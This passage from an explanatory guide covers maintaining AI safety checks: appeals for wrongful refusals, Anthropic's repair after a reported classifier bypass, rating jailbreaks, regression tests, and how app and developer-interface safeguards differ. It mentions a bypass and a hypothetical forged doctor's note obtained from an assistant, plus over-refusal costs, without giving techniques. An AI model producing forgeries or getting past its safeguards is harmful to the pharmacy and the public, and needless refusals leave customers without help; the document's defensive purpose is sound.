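Microsoft describes an appeal process for businesses that use OpenAI's models through Azure. When Microsoft confirms abusive behaviour, it emails the customer and, except in severe or recurring cases, typically lets them explain or fix the problem. If the customer fails to do so, Microsoft may suspend or end their access.

The pharmacy's customers need something quicker, because most will be objecting to a single refusal. A "This was a mistake" button could send the conversation and its log entry to a staff member, who would answer within a working day and could correct the result. The button should sit beside the link to the pharmacist, so that customers with urgent questions don't have to wait for an appeal.

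The check wrongly flags 998 customers a day, so if 2% of them appeal, staff will have about 20 cases to read each day. Upheld appeals can go into the harmless test set. Like other complaints, they can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate. Staff will also learn almost nothing from them about misses, since few people complain when a chatbot answers a request it should have refused.

### Anthropic's repair of July 2026

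Repairing a safety check can change the consequences of its mistakes, as the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 shows. Anthropic restored access to the model on 1 July 2026, 19 days after suspending it. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and found both extraordinarily strong.

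The 99% figure covers the specific technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles other methods. Anthropic also didn't say how much false positives increased during routine coding, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the increase. The case for accepting more false positives was also weaker than usual, because Anthropic had found that less capable models could produce the same results.

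Suppose someone finds a way to get a forged doctor's note from the pharmacy chain's assistant. The chain retrains its check, which now blocks 199 of 200 variations of the method but wrongly flags 60 harmless messages a day instead of 20. If the chain still counts a missed forgery as 50 times as bad as a false positive, the 40 extra false positives are as bad as 0.8 missed forgeries a day, so the retraining is worthwhile only if it stops more than 0.8 forgeries a day. If one person has used the method once, a narrower fix would be better.

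How quickly to act on a bypass depends on how serious it is. Anthropic has proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gain, the number of tasks they unlock, the effort needed to turn them into an attack, and how easily others could find them. It also opened a reporting programme for security researchers and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. A pharmacy needs at least a reporting address that someone checks every day.

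### Which tests to rerun

A repair to a check should be tested on both harmful and harmless examples, or staff will see only its benefit.

| What changed | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| The main model | Complete conversations through every check, including crisis replies and repairs |
| The written rules | All the test sets, after staff have relabelled them |
| A classifier or threshold | The harmful, harmless and borderline sets in every language, all earlier bypasses, and a speed test |
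| Instructions, tools or leaflets | Ordinary messages sent exactly as the app sends them, starting with "hello" |
| Nothing at the pharmacy | A small fixed set every night, in case a supplier has changed its model or filter |

When Airbnb changes the format of a tool in Dynamic Response, it updates both the model's instructions and the software that validates the model's requests at the same time, then tests them in a shadow deployment. Airbnb held back one development version because it failed an internal risk test, even though it had passed the tests for correct answers and for answers supported by evidence.

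Airbnb logs each component separately, so it can roll back only the one that caused a problem. The pharmacy should keep the previous version of every check so it can do the same. It should also periodically switch off each check in a test copy of the system and confirm that customers would see the planned reply.

### Different protection in the app and the developer interface

Test results may apply only to the interface the testers used. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes an earlier dispute over Proof News' 2024 tests, which checked election answers through developer interfaces. Staff at Meta and Google said they expected their work on accuracy to show best in the consumer versions. Anthropic said its election safeguards would come to the Claude chatbot first.

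*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI services, conducted before the 2026 US midterms and commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The answers included inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates, and accuracy differed substantially between services and between English and Spanish questions. Readers can apply this comparison to the apps that voters use only if they know which interface the testers used for each service.

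Claude's consumer app includes measures that a test through the developer interface would probably miss. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes instructions on political neutrality that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai, and a banner that directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner doesn't correct Claude's answer, so a test that scored only the text would still count an incorrect polling date as an error.

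Anthropic's tests don't show how much these measures improve accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in one test, half of them harmful and half legitimate, but the test measured compliance with Anthropic's election policy, not the accuracy of facts about voting. A fair comparison would put the same factual questions to the same model through both interfaces on the same day.

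The pharmacy's customers use the chain's own website and phone app, not Claude.ai or a bare developer interface, so the nightly test should run through both the website and the app. Different programmers may have built the two, and a check connected only to the website would leave every app customer unprotected.
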